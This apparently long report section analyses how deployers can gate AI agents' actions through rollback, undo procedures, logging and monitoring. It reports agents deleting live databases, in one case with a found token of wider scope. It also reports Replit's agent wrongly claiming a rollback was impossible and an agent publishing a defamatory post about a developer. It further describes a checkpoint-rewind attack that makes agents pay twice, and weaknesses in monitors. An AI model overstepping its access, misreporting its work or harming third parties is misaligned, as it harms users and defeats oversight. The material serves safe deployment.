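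The post put no money at risk and named one person, so a gate based on spending or the number of people affected would have let it through. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. That isolation could protect the operator's files and accounts, but it did not protect Shambaugh.

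Readers then spread the harm. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica published an article about the dispute that contained AI-fabricated quotations attributed to him, and later withdrew it. Nobody could have predicted these effects by counting the people named in the original post.

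The agent's anonymous operator came forward in mid-February and apologised. He claims that he neither ordered the post nor read it before publication, but he left the agent running for six days afterwards. In activity records collected by Shambaugh, the post appears eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of regular activity that continued day and night. That pattern suggests nobody was directing each step, although the operator could have given an instruction earlier. 404 Media cautions that people often overstate how independently such agents act.

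Whatever the answer, a deployer could require approval for any public text that names a private individual, which software can detect reasonably well. Under that rule, the operator would have seen the post before anyone else did. The rule wouldn't stop an operator who wanted the attack, so the person attacked also needs someone to complain to.

### Routes for people who never used the agent

Shambaugh could publish a detailed reply the same day because he had the time and already understood how such agents worked, but he couldn't find out who was responsible. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a company with the same problem. Its online service slows down because a badly configured agent sends it millions of queries an hour, and the company can see the traffic but can't identify the account behind it.

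The paper's method for tracing agents uses a marker that an authority places in material the agent reads. An honest operator's software passes the marker to the company that supplies the model, which can then use it to find the account. The method can't work the same way if the operator runs a freely available model on a personal computer, since no supplier sees the text. Shambaugh wants rules that make operators identifiable and liable, and wants to require platforms to enforce them.

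Identifying the operator is only the first step. *When Agents Act Unwatched* proposes that people who never used an agent should be able to challenge what it did to them. They would need four things:

- notice that the action happened
- a reference number that identifies it
- a named organisation that must review the challenge
- a remedy if the challenge succeeds

Third parties wouldn't need the original instructions or access to the agent to object. For example, whenever a retailer sends an order history to a new address, it could also write to the address already on file, with a reference number and a way to object. If a thief had taken over a customer's account and changed the address, the customer would still hear about the email, as long as the retailer had kept the old address.

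Published work on agents rarely describes a way to contest an agent's action. The paper examined 63 public sources, including research papers and technical documentation. Thirty clearly covered effects on third parties, but only one clearly described a way to contest an action, and it concerned AI design in general rather than a working agent. The sources weren't a representative sample, and one person did most of the coding. Companies may also have complaint procedures that they don't describe in technical documents. The study shows a gap in what outsiders can look up, but it can't show how often a complaint would succeed.

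*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, lets people contest certain fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and ask for a human to intervene. The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer for certain high-risk systems, but legislators have postponed the rules for those systems to 2 December 2027. Both rights concern decisions about a person. An email sent to the wrong address isn't obviously a decision about the customer, so the customer would probably have to rely on other parts of data-protection law.

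The book recommends a kind of explanation better suited to agents, covering why the agent acted, whose instruction it followed, which source it used and what permission it had. For the stolen account, that explanation would show that someone had changed the address a minute before asking for the order history.

Individual complaints work best when the victim is easy to identify. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) found that people who suffer a tangible harm usually contest it themselves, while public-interest groups step in when the harm is diffuse or hard to attribute. A complaints process that accepts only the account holder would therefore exclude the groups most likely to contest diffuse harm.

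### Terms agreed between organisations

Companies whose agents deal with each other can settle some of these questions in advance. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, starts from the fact that a company can't reverse a deal on its own once another organisation has accepted it. A supplier, for example, may already have shipped the goods or hired a subcontractor.

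In one example, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware. Partway through several days of negotiations, the company realises it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller did nothing wrong, and the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

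Reid and colleagues recommend several terms that would help:

- **Shared vocabulary.** Both companies agree what "place order" and "authorise payment" commit them to.
- **Confirmation.** Both agents restate the terms in a fixed format before the deal becomes binding, so that a person can compare them.
- **Clearance period.** The deal takes effect only after a delay, during which either company can intervene.
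- **Disputes and cancellation.** The contract names an arbitrator, says what counts as evidence and allows time to cancel large commitments.
- **Incident reporting.** Each company tells the others about failures that might also affect them.

A clearance period would have given the hardware buyer time to notice the price. But the seller must hold the goods during that period for a buyer who may withdraw, so the companies have to decide who pays for the wait.

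These terms mainly protect the organisations that sign them. Reid and colleagues describe how sellers' pricing agents might learn to keep prices high without being told to collude. The sellers would profit at their customers' expense, so a contract among the sellers can't be relied on to protect the customers. On the open internet, an agent may also deal with parties that haven't signed any terms.

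### What a gate can count, and what comes out later

Before the email goes out, software can check whether the address is on file, how many customers' data the message contains and whether an account has a privacy request. Before the agent overwrites the notes, software can count the records and list the systems that read them. Software can't look up who will forward the email or which customer was waiting for something urgent. The retailer has to learn those things from the people affected, and it may never learn them.

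Complaints undercount the harm, but the retailer can estimate by how much. Suppose 12 customers complain after the agent overwrites the notes. The retailer phones a random 100 of the 3,000 and finds that 8 had a failed delivery. That suggests about 240 failed deliveries, with a plausible range from roughly 120 to 450. The retailer could then use the ratio of about 20 failures per complaint to interpret complaints after a similar error.

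Incident databases have larger gaps. They mostly record single events, so they miss harm that builds up over months, and companies have little incentive to publish problems they find in their own products. A deployer can use these databases to learn what kinds of harm to look for, but not how often its own agent causes them.

A phone survey wouldn't work for the misdirected emails, because customers can't report a disclosure they don't know about. The two organisations that Anthropic first reached after its July review hadn't noticed the break-ins either. Anthropic had found the break-ins by searching the records of 141,006 test runs, and that search missed the fourth incident. The retailer would have to search its records for order histories sent to unfamiliar addresses, and then tell the customers.

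## Does a rollback path make an action reversible?

When the retailer discovers that a customer's order history went to a stranger, it can delete the email from its sent folder, but the stranger still has a copy. It can also send the customer a voucher, which may be fair but doesn't make her address private again.

The voucher compensates the customer without restoring anything. Deleting the visible result neither restores nor compensates if someone has already read, copied or acted on it. Software may label restoration, compensation or deletion as "undo", so a gate that checks only whether an undo command exists will treat them alike. Waghmare and Sufi call the existence of such a command "an insufficient justification for autonomy".

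### Snapshots, version histories and sagas

The common ways to undo an agent's work all depend on something that the deployer sets up before the agent acts.

A snapshot is a copy of a system's whole state at one moment. With a method called copy-on-write, the snapshot and the live system share their stored data, and the system copies only the parts that change later. Neon, which supplies databases to the coding platform Replit, uses this method and typically keeps the history for up to seven days. A snapshot has to cover everything that changes together. Neon warns in a post on checkpoints that if an agent alters both an app's code and its database structure, restoring only the code can leave the two mismatched and cause new errors.

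A version history records changes one by one, so someone can reverse a single change and keep the rest. Programmers use Git for this, but it can restore only saved versions of the files it tracks.

The saga pattern suits tasks that involve several organisations, where no single copy holds everything. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply it to groups of AI agents and credit the idea to the computer scientists Garcia-Molina and Salem. The designer pairs each step, T, with a compensating step, C. If the fourth step fails, the system compensates for the first three in reverse order:

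T1 → T2 → T3 → T4 fails → C3 → C2 → C1

Suppose an agent books a flight, a hotel and a train, and then can't hire a car. The system cancels the train, the hotel and the flight, in that order. To do so, it needs a record of what each step did, how to compensate for it, what the compensation requires and which steps depend on which.

A saga has three weaknesses. Each booking takes effect immediately, so the hotel may turn away another guest before the cancellation arrives. The compensating step may also no longer work when the system runs it, for instance because the free cancellation period has ended. Finally, the system runs compensating steps only when a step fails. The software records an order for the wrong stock as a success, so nothing triggers the cancellation until somebody notices.

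### Experiments with undo procedures

Waghmare and Sufi tested several undo procedures by making a change, sometimes adding someone else's later change, and then trying to reverse the first one. For text files, they compared three procedures. The simplest restores the whole saved file. A more cautious one does so only if nobody has edited the file since. The third, a merge, compares the saved original with the agent's version and the current version to work out who made which edits.

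| Procedure | No later edit | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit on the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole file | Original restored | Later edit erased | Later edit erased |
| Restore only if unchanged | Original restored | Stopped, later edit kept | Stopped, later edit kept |
| Merge | Original restored | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept | Stopped, later edit kept |

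The results were the same for all four test files. Restoring the whole file erased any later work by a colleague. The merge could separate the two edits when they were in different paragraphs, but it left overlapping edits for a person to resolve.

The standard way to undo a Git commit (a saved set of changes) had a similar problem. It worked in ordinary cases, but when the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, it restored the files and lost Git's record that a merge was pending. If a colleague had made another commit after the agent's, going back one step removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's.

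Matching the earlier state exactly can be a sign of damage. In one database test, the agent created a table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but destroyed the new row, and a check that compared the database before and after would have reported a perfect recovery.

The researchers got better results with a more selective method, which saved the old value of a database entry and restored it only if the agent's value was still there. This reversed the agent's change while keeping later changes to other rows. If someone had since changed the same row, the method left it alone.

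Waghmare and Sufi also closed browser tabs that contained unfinished drafts. Reopening the tab recovered an unsaved draft from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Unsaved drafts in a rich-text editor were lost in all three browsers. When the page had saved every keystroke on the computer, the full draft came back in all three. An agent can't tell from the tool's name whether a draft will be recoverable after it closes the tab.

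All of these experiments used small synthetic cases, with two or four variants of each text, and none involved two people writing at the same time. The researchers chose cases to test particular claims, so the results don't show how often undo fails in practice. But one counterexample disproves a claim that an undo always works. The draft registry had classed Git commits as restorable based on the procedure that lost the merge record.

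### Restoring an agent's checkpoint

Agent software often saves checkpoints of the agent's own working state, such as its conversation. If the agent crashes, the software reloads the last checkpoint and the agent carries on from there. Reloading does not undo anything the agent has already done at a bank or supplier, and the agent loses its record of having done it.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, describe how a dishonest payee could exploit this:

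1. The agent generates a random reference number and sends Bob $500.
2. It calls a receipt service that Bob controls, and the service's malformed reply crashes the agent.
3. The software reloads a checkpoint from before the transfer.
4. The agent sends the $500 again with a new reference number, so Bob receives $1,000.

Payment systems usually catch accidental repeats by checking for a reference number they have already processed. This works for conventional programs because they resend the same request. When a language model retries a payment, it writes the request again and may give it a different number, so the system treats it as a separate payment.

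Zheng and colleagues tested checkpoint restores with a simulated bank and the model Qwen3-32B running in Claude Code. All 10 trials that restored a checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, and none of the 10 without a restore did. The test covered only one model, but the researchers also found reports of related faults in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, including repeated charges and emails sent twice. A deployer could prevent the simplest duplicates by having ordinary software derive the payment's reference number from the invoice, so a second attempt carries the same number.

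Rewinding can also restore a permission the agent has already used. In another scenario, a manager gives single-use approval to delete one customer's data. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to just after the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. The simulated service accepted the old approval in both attempts when it checked only that the approval was genuine, but refused it when it also kept a list of used approvals.

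Zheng and colleagues propose a defence, ACRFence, that would log every irreversible call outside the agent. After a restore, a second model would compare each new call with the log. If the call repeats an earlier one, the agent would get the recorded answer and the new call wouldn't run. If the recipient or amount differs, the call would wait until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work. They haven't built ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) has since presented REMIT, a system of the same type that works inside the agent's own software.

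Rollback mechanisms are still rare in research on long-running agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works and found that only 27 offered one.

### Searching for an undo before the call

A gate can look for a way to undo an action before allowing it. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built such a gate in *POLAR*, using a table of undo relations that a person who knows the tools writes in advance. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR searches the table for a sequence of calls that would reverse it, checks any conditions against the current data and gives each step a score.

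| What the table records about a tool | Score of the step |
|---|---|
| Another tool reverses it exactly | *w* |
| It is reversible if a condition holds | *w* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for it | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| It uses something up for good, or affects the outside world | 0 |

Here *w* is the table author's confidence in the entry, from 0 to 1, and the loss represents costs such as a cancellation fee. A sequence's score is the score of its weakest step. POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80 or if it can't find a complete sequence. If the author is 0.95 confident that a booking can be cancelled and counts the fee as a loss of 0.1, the step scores 0.855 and passes. If the same sequence also had to reverse a message to an outsider, the sequence would score 0.

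Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, using six mostly small models. The average task score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. For Qwen3-8B on the airline tasks, it rose from 0.35 to 0.46. For gpt-oss-120B on the retail tasks, it fell from 0.46 to 0.21, probably because POLAR refused legitimate requests. It blocked 150 of that model's attempts to process returns because the table listed returns as affecting the outside world.

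The gains don't show that the search itself helped. The researchers also tested a version that accepted only exact inverses, and it refused nearly every change because the airline's table contained none. That version still gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full search in the same set of tests. The task score also doesn't measure harm prevented.

POLAR never ran the undo sequences it found, so each one is a prediction that recovery would work. A deployer could still use them as a list of recovery procedures to test, and when the gate refuses a call, a reviewer can dispute a specific entry in the table.

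### Replit's agent and the rollback it ruled out

In July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's AI agent when it deleted the app's live database, even though he had declared a freeze on changes. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. On 18 July, Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work". Fortune credits Lemkin with recovering the data manually, whereas Fast Company, as quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit with the recovery.

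An agent's statement that something is beyond recovery is therefore weak evidence, and believing it can make the loss permanent. A company with seven days of history that believed such a statement for eight days would no longer be able to recover the data. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent. Replit's own documentation would have helped, because the quick-start guide described a rollback that covers database changes, as The Stack points out.

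The same guide says a rollback discards everything done after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits. It would work like the whole-file restore in the experiments, so the longer a user waits before rolling back, the more good work the rollback removes along with the mistake.

After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced changes that included automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Separation is the most useful of these for a gate because it can prevent the deletion instead of relying on someone to recover from it.

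### PocketOS and the missing 48 hours

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage their bookings. An agent deleted its live database on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this sequence:

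1. The agent was working in a staging environment, where developers test changes, and ran into a problem with login details.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data.
3. It found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions.
4. It deleted the volume, which held the live database, in a single call that took nine seconds.

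The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's explanation of its own behaviour may not give the real cause, but the deletion was not limited to staging.

When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's website, they had 48 hours to reverse it. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the API the agent used deleted volumes immediately, with no way for the customer to undo the deletion. Testing the undo feature on the website would therefore have wrongly suggested that customers could also undo the agent's deletions.

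The backups seemed to be gone too. Crane wrote that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, and that the newest copy he could restore was three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything newer. That Saturday, rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

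Railway recovered the data within three days of the deletion. Good Morning America reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the website, and that Railway also keeps off-site disaster backups. Railway now holds deletions made through its API for 48 hours and also delays the deletion of backups.

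The data was recoverable all along, but for more than a day Crane had no way to recover it and no assurance that anyone else could. Restoring the database also couldn't undo what the rental companies had lost on Saturday. A gate that checked only whether a copy existed somewhere would have rated this deletion as reversible.

### Who can restore, and until when

Some deployers depend on their provider to restore a backup. Another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, had no backup of their own after an accidental command on a live database. They had to ask Railway's engineers to look for a disaster backup, then ask for someone more senior to take up the request. A customer in this position has only a possible rollback path until someone with the necessary access agrees to act.

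An undo window also has to include working hours. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon. Even if the 48 hours had applied, they would have ended on Sunday afternoon, before an office that closes at weekends reopened. The retailer should compare the length of each window with its own opening hours and how long its staff usually take to notice a mistake.

Backups can also be incomplete. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that the backups saved only part of the data. A successful backup job shows only that the software wrote a file. To find out whether the file is usable, someone has to load it into a separate system, compare the contents and time the procedure.

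### Looser limits because an undo exists

Replit's user documentation page *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* opens with "With Replit, you never have to worry about losing your work." An undo button makes it easier to experiment, which is a good reason to have one. But it can also lead a deployer to let the agent do more without review, which cancels some or all of the safety gained.

Suppose a working undo removes 90 percent of the loss from each mistake. If the retailer responds by allowing ten times as many unreviewed changes, its expected loss returns to its original level. If half of the restores fail, the undo removes only 45 percent of the loss, and the retailer's expected loss is five and a half times the original. Deployers should therefore base limits on the recovery rate they have measured, and tighten them again when a restore test fails.

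### The overwritten delivery notes

The retailer's agent can overwrite the delivery notes of 3,000 customers, and the retailer makes a backup every night. Potions' *Automated Backups*, a hosting service's documentation, describes a common arrangement in which the software copies the entire database into one file at 2 a.m., stores it on the same server and keeps a set number of recent copies.

Suppose the agent overwrites the notes at 10 a.m., a customer adds a gate code at noon, and staff discover the mistake at 4 p.m. Loading the backup over the live database would restore the old notes, but it would also erase the gate code and every order customers placed in the last 14 hours. That would probably do more harm than the bad notes.

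Staff should instead load the backup into a separate database and copy back only the notes that the agent changed and nobody has edited since. This selective method worked in the database experiment. It would still lose any note that a customer changed between 2 a.m. and 10 a.m., so the agent should run immediately after the backup or wait for a fresh copy.

The nightly backup justifies letting the agent overwrite the notes unattended only if all of the following are true:

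1. The backup finished successfully and includes every note as it stood just before the agent started.
2. Staff have recently restored notes from a backup of this kind, checked them and recorded how long it took.
3. Neither the agent nor any login details it can find are able to delete or alter the backups, and at least one copy is on another server.
4. The retailer keeps each copy for longer than a bad note usually takes to come to light.
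5. Someone who is allowed to restore the notes, and knows how, is on duty until the deadline for doing so.
6. The procedure keeps changes that customers and staff have made since the agent ran.
7. Couriers' phones don't download the new notes until that deadline has passed.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because couriers need current notes. Meeting it also prevents a harm that no backup can reverse. If the agent puts one customer's gate code on another customer's record, a courier may read it or pass it on. Even after the retailer corrects the record, the first customer needs a new code.

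Even when the procedure is sound, some cost remains. If *r* is the chance that staff restore the notes in time, *k* is the cost that remains after a successful restore, and *c* is the cost if they don't succeed, then:

expected loss = *p* × (*r* × *k* + (1 − *r*) × *c*)

Suppose a bad overwrite costs €12,000 if it stands and €600 if staff reverse it, and that checking a sample of the new notes beforehand costs €15 in staff time. With no backup, the check is worthwhile once the chance of a bad overwrite exceeds one in 800. A restore that works 95 percent of the time raises that threshold to about one in 78, but one that works half the time raises it only to one in 420. If an agent gets one bulk update in 50 wrong, the check is worthwhile in all three cases.

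## Does seeing an action make it safer?

The retailer's software logs every email its agent sends. If nobody reads the log until a customer complains that her order history went to a stranger, the log can only help explain the mistake.

People use the word observability for three different things:

- Preview is seeing an action before it takes effect, for example by reading an email before it goes out.
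- Detection is noticing an error after the action, for example by spotting the wrong quantity in a supplier's confirmation.
- Reconstruction is working out later what happened and why.

Preview and detection can limit the harm from an action. Reconstruction comes too late for that, but it can show the deployer what to change and help a court or insurer decide who should pay. For example, searching its test records allowed Anthropic to contact the companies its models had broken into.

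Whether a log entry serves detection or reconstruction depends on when someone reads it, such as a buyer an hour after the order or a lawyer a year later. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had to improve detection after agents in one of its tests took sustained action against real people. It now monitors its tests as they run, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

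Seeing an error is useful only if a person or system responds to it. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can prevent harm by triggering an automatic safeguard or a human review. Reviewing an action before it runs leaves the most options, because nothing has happened yet. But it delays every action, and people who receive many approval requests often approve them without reading them.

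### Noticing in time

Detection allows a deployer to reverse an action only if the whole response fits within the undo window:

time to notice + time to decide + time to undo < undo window

The time to notice runs from when the action takes effect until someone able to respond sees the error, which may be long after the software sends an alert. If an alert goes out at 2 a.m. and the buyer reads it at 9 a.m., those seven hours are part of the time to notice.

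Suppose the agent places a wrong €9,000 stock order, which the retailer can cancel free of charge for 24 hours. If the buyer reads an alert within an hour, takes four hours to establish that the order is wrong and needs one more to cancel it, at least 18 hours remain.

If the retailer instead checks its orders once a week, and errors fall evenly through the week, only one wrong order in seven is less than 24 hours old when it checks. Deciding and cancelling take five hours, so the retailer can cancel only those less than 19 hours old, about one wrong order in nine.

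The table compares the options for an agent that gets 5 percent of its orders wrong, assuming the wrong goods are worthless to the retailer and each check finds every error.

| How the retailer looks for errors | Wrong orders cancelled in time | Expected loss per order |
|---|---|---|
| Alert that the buyer reads within an hour | All | €0 |
| Daily check | 79% | €94 |
| Weekly check | 11% | €399 |
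| No check | None | €450 |

The daily check misses orders placed in the first five hours after the previous check. If staff check at 9 a.m. every day, the retailer could close that gap by blocking the agent from ordering between 9 a.m. and 2 p.m. If the supplier allowed only four hours for cancellation, no rescheduling would help. Even an instant alert would come too late, so the retailer would have to decide faster or preview the order.

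The misdirected email has no undo window, so detecting the mistake can't reverse it. A quick warning might still let the customer protect herself, but nobody knows how long she has before the stranger uses the information. Previewing the email before it goes out is the only reliable protection in this case.

Detecting an error can also prevent repeats. If the agent misreads the returns policy and staff notice after five wrong refunds of €40, they can stop the next 25 and save €1,000, even if they never recover the first €200.

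### How engineers rate detection

In failure mode and effects analysis, a method that US military procedures described in 1949, engineers list the ways each part of a system could fail. They rate each failure separately for how bad it would be, how often it is likely to happen and how hard it would be to detect. One common detection scale runs from 1, for a fault that a test will certainly catch, to 6, for a fault that operators and maintenance staff won't notice.

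The detection rating helps engineers decide where to add a test, a sensor or an inspection. If two faults are equally serious and frequent, the one that is harder to detect needs attention first. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q9 (R1) on quality risk management* (2023), written for drug makers, is similar. It defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, notes that some methods also count detectability, and includes better detection as a way to control risk.

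A good detection rating doesn't make a fault harmless. A standard teaching example is a leaking seal in an aircraft's brakes. The aircraft's computers test for low brake pressure every minute, so the fault gets the best possible detection rating, but a warning is of limited use to a pilot who is already on the runway. The analysis still classes the risk as unacceptable because the leak could cause a collision during landing, and it calls for a second, independent brake channel or seal.

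Engineers may also record how long a fault is likely to stay hidden. A computer might find it in seconds, an inspection between flights in eight hours, and a major overhaul in two years. These times are more useful to a deployer than a rating from 1 to 6, because it can compare them directly with the undo window. (Multiplying the three ratings into one score creates problems of its own.)

### What logs miss

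*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, lists what practitioners and researchers find hard about monitoring AI. It draws on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It does not estimate how often each difficulty leads to harm.

Several basic questions had no agreed answer, including how often to check a system and who should do it. Participants also said it was often unclear what should happen once monitoring finds something unusual. Working that out could easily take longer than the time available to undo the action. A buyer who notices a suspicious order on Saturday, while it can still be cancelled, may lose the €9,000 because they don't know who is allowed to cancel it.

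Many logs record commands but not their consequences. An entry that reads "3,000 records updated" shows that the tool worked but not whether the new delivery notes are correct. An error would show up as a failed delivery in the courier's system. Rao and colleagues report that organisations struggle to combine logs from separate systems, and that the correct answers needed to check an AI system's work often arrive late or never. The retailer could give each bulk update a reference number and attach it to the deliveries that use the new notes. A sudden rise in failures under one number would point to the update that caused them.

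The next difficulty is finding time to read the logs. If an agent handles 2,000 refunds a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, a day's log takes almost 17 hours to read. Software can pick out suspicious entries, but false alarms soon outnumber real errors. Suppose ten of the 2,000 refunds are wrong, and the software flags nine of them along with 5 percent of the correct ones. Staff have to read about 109 alerts to find nine errors. Checking a random sample of 50 refunds a day would be less work and could help the retailer estimate its error rate. But the sample would contain a wrong refund only about once every four days, so it would rarely catch an error in time.

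Alerts can also stop working without anyone noticing. If a software update renames the refund tool, an alert that looks for the old name will never go off again, and the retailer may take the silence to mean nothing is wrong. Sending a harmless test alert every day would expose the fault.

An agent may be able to alter the records of its own actions, and it might do so without meaning to hide anything, for example by deleting old logs to clear disk space. The retailer should keep the log on a separate system that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes or deletions, and the agent should have no way to get the login details for that system. Leaving a password out of the agent's instructions isn't enough, since the PocketOS agent deleted a database using a token it had found in an unrelated file. The log entries should also come from the tools rather than from agents' summaries, because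 a log of summaries would record agents' mistakes as facts. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told Jason Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work.

Some harm is visible only to the victim. When a retailer's agent wrongly refuses a refund, no money moves and no tool reports an error. Rao and colleagues note that people may not report a problem if reporting is too much work or they don't know they can. They also warn that a harm spread across thousands of people may be impossible to observe in any single case. The retailer could have staff recheck a random sample of refusals, which would find some errors without relying on complaints.

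More logging can also create a risk. If the log stores the full text of every email, it becomes a second copy of every order history the agent has sent, and a leak would be far worse than one misdirected email. The retailer could store only the order number and the address, and let authorised staff look up the rest.

### When the log and the live system disagree

A log is also misleading if a change goes through but the software crashes before recording it. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines*, propose changing the live system to match the log when this happens.

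One example is a software update for a robot arm. The arm runs the new version for a trial period while a separate program measures how well it performs. If the measuring program crashes, the log may show a failed update while the arm is still running the new version. Operators of web services often leave a half-finished update running until someone decides what to do, since a partly updated website is usually better than none. A half-updated robot arm, however, might make an unsafe movement.

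Under the proposed rule, the software works in this order:

1. Before the update, it saves the old version and prepares a procedure for restoring it.
2. If anything fails during the trial, or the trial passes its deadline, it runs that procedure.
3. It then records the outcome. "Rolled back" means that the old version is running again, and "failed" means that the restoration didn't work and a person must check the arm.

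The software writes the last log entry after trying to restore the old version, so the log records what happened rather than what the software was about to do.

Qin and colleagues tested the rule by causing failures at 12 points in the process, in 1,200 trials. With the rule in force, the log was correct about the live system in all 600 trials, including 200 in which the restoration failed and the log flagged the problem. With the restoration step switched off, the log was correct in 200 of 600 trials. The researchers acknowledge that most of this gap follows from the design, because leaving out the restoration guarantees a mismatch in the other 400. The trials therefore show that the software follows its rule, but not how often ordinary systems end up with a false log. They also didn't cover a forced shutdown of the whole program, which would prevent the restoration from running.

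The rule suits systems that the deployer controls, but the log can't be authoritative about what an outsider has received. If the retailer's software crashes while the agent is overwriting delivery notes, restoring the old notes makes the data match the log again. If it crashes after sending an email but before logging it, the only way to correct the log is to add the missing entry.

Treating the log as authoritative can also destroy good work. If a colleague's correction never reached the log, restoring the logged state would erase it. Qin and colleagues reduce this risk by refusing a second update to the same function until the first has finished. Treating the log as authoritative also doesn't ensure that an action was right, since a log can match the live system and still contain an order for the wrong stock.

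### Measuring what gets noticed

If a deployer relaxes its limits for agents with good observability, it has to measure observability. The easiest measure is the share of actions it logs, but that could reach 100 percent without anyone reading the logs. Participants in the NIST workshops raised related concerns about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being informative once it becomes a target, and the streetlight effect, the tendency to look where data are plentiful instead of where the problem is likely to be.

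A better measure is the share of errors that staff notice early enough to reverse. To estimate it, the retailer could get a supplier's agreement to plant 20 wrong orders over several months, without telling the staff who check orders, and count how many they cancel within 24 hours. More logging would raise that share only if it helped someone catch a wrong order in time.

Planted errors also help regulators compare companies. Suppose two retailers' agents each place 100 wrong orders in a year, and the first retailer notices 80 of them while the second notices 10. A regulator comparing incident reports would conclude that the second retailer's agent was eight times safer, although the agents are equally bad and the second retailer loses far more money. Penalising the companies that look hardest would further weaken their incentive to report incidents.

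The regulator could correct the figures by dividing the number of errors each retailer noticed by the share of planted errors it caught:

estimated errors = errors noticed ÷ share of planted errors noticed

If the first retailer caught 16 of 20 planted errors and the second caught 2 of 20, the estimated numbers of wrong orders are 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100 and 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100. The second estimate is very rough, since catching 2 of 20 is consistent with a true detection rate from about 1 to 32 percent, which would mean roughly 30 to 800 wrong orders. Even so, the regulator could see from it that the low incident count is weak evidence of safety. Both estimates also depend on planted errors being about as hard to spot as real ones.

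### Limits that depend on a monitor

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor frontier AI models are weakening. A limit that was safe because a monitor caught most errors may therefore become unsafe when the deployer changes the model.

Monitoring can greatly raise the error rate at which human review becomes worthwhile. Without monitoring, a €3 review of a €9,000 order is worthwhile once the chance of error passes one in 3,000. If monitoring catches 90 percent of wrong orders in time for a free cancellation, the average cost of an error falls to €900 and the threshold rises to one in 300. An agent that gets one order in 500 wrong can then work unattended. If the monitor catches only 60 percent of a new model's errors, the threshold falls to one in 1,200, and an agent with the same error rate needs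 a review for every order.

The deployer should therefore include in the calibration record the detection rate on which a limit depends, and repeat the test with planted errors before applying the looser limit to a new model.

AISI focuses mainly on monitors that review an agent's actions and written reasoning, but deployers can also use evidence that doesn't depend on understanding the model. A supplier's confirmation shows what the agent ordered and a bank statement shows what it paid, even if the agent wrote down no reasoning. Neither record can undo a sent email, so the retailer should keep a fixed rule for emails to unfamiliar addresses however good its monitoring becomes.

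## How should the measures be combined?

A gate may use several measures, but it has to make one decision about each action. Suppose the retailer rates severity, irreversibility and difficulty of detection from 1 to 5. Emailing an order history to an unfamiliar address gets 2, 5 and 2, because most recipients would do little harm with it, nobody can recall the email, and software flags such emails within minutes. Overwriting 3,000 delivery notes gets 3 on all three. The way the retailer combines the ratings determines which action staff should review first.

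| Rule | Email (2, 5, 2) | Delivery notes (3, 3, 3) | First in line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the ratings | 20 | 27 | Notes |
| Take the worst rating | 5 | 3 | Email |
| Let irreversibility choose the treatment | Approval before it goes out | Save a copy, then run | Email |

If staff have time for only one review and rank actions by multiplying the ratings, they will review the notes, which they could have restored, and the email will go out unreviewed. If a faster alert cut the detection rating from 2 to 1, the email's score would halve to 10 and its priority would fall further, even though staff still couldn't recall it after the alert.

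### Why multiplying ratings fails

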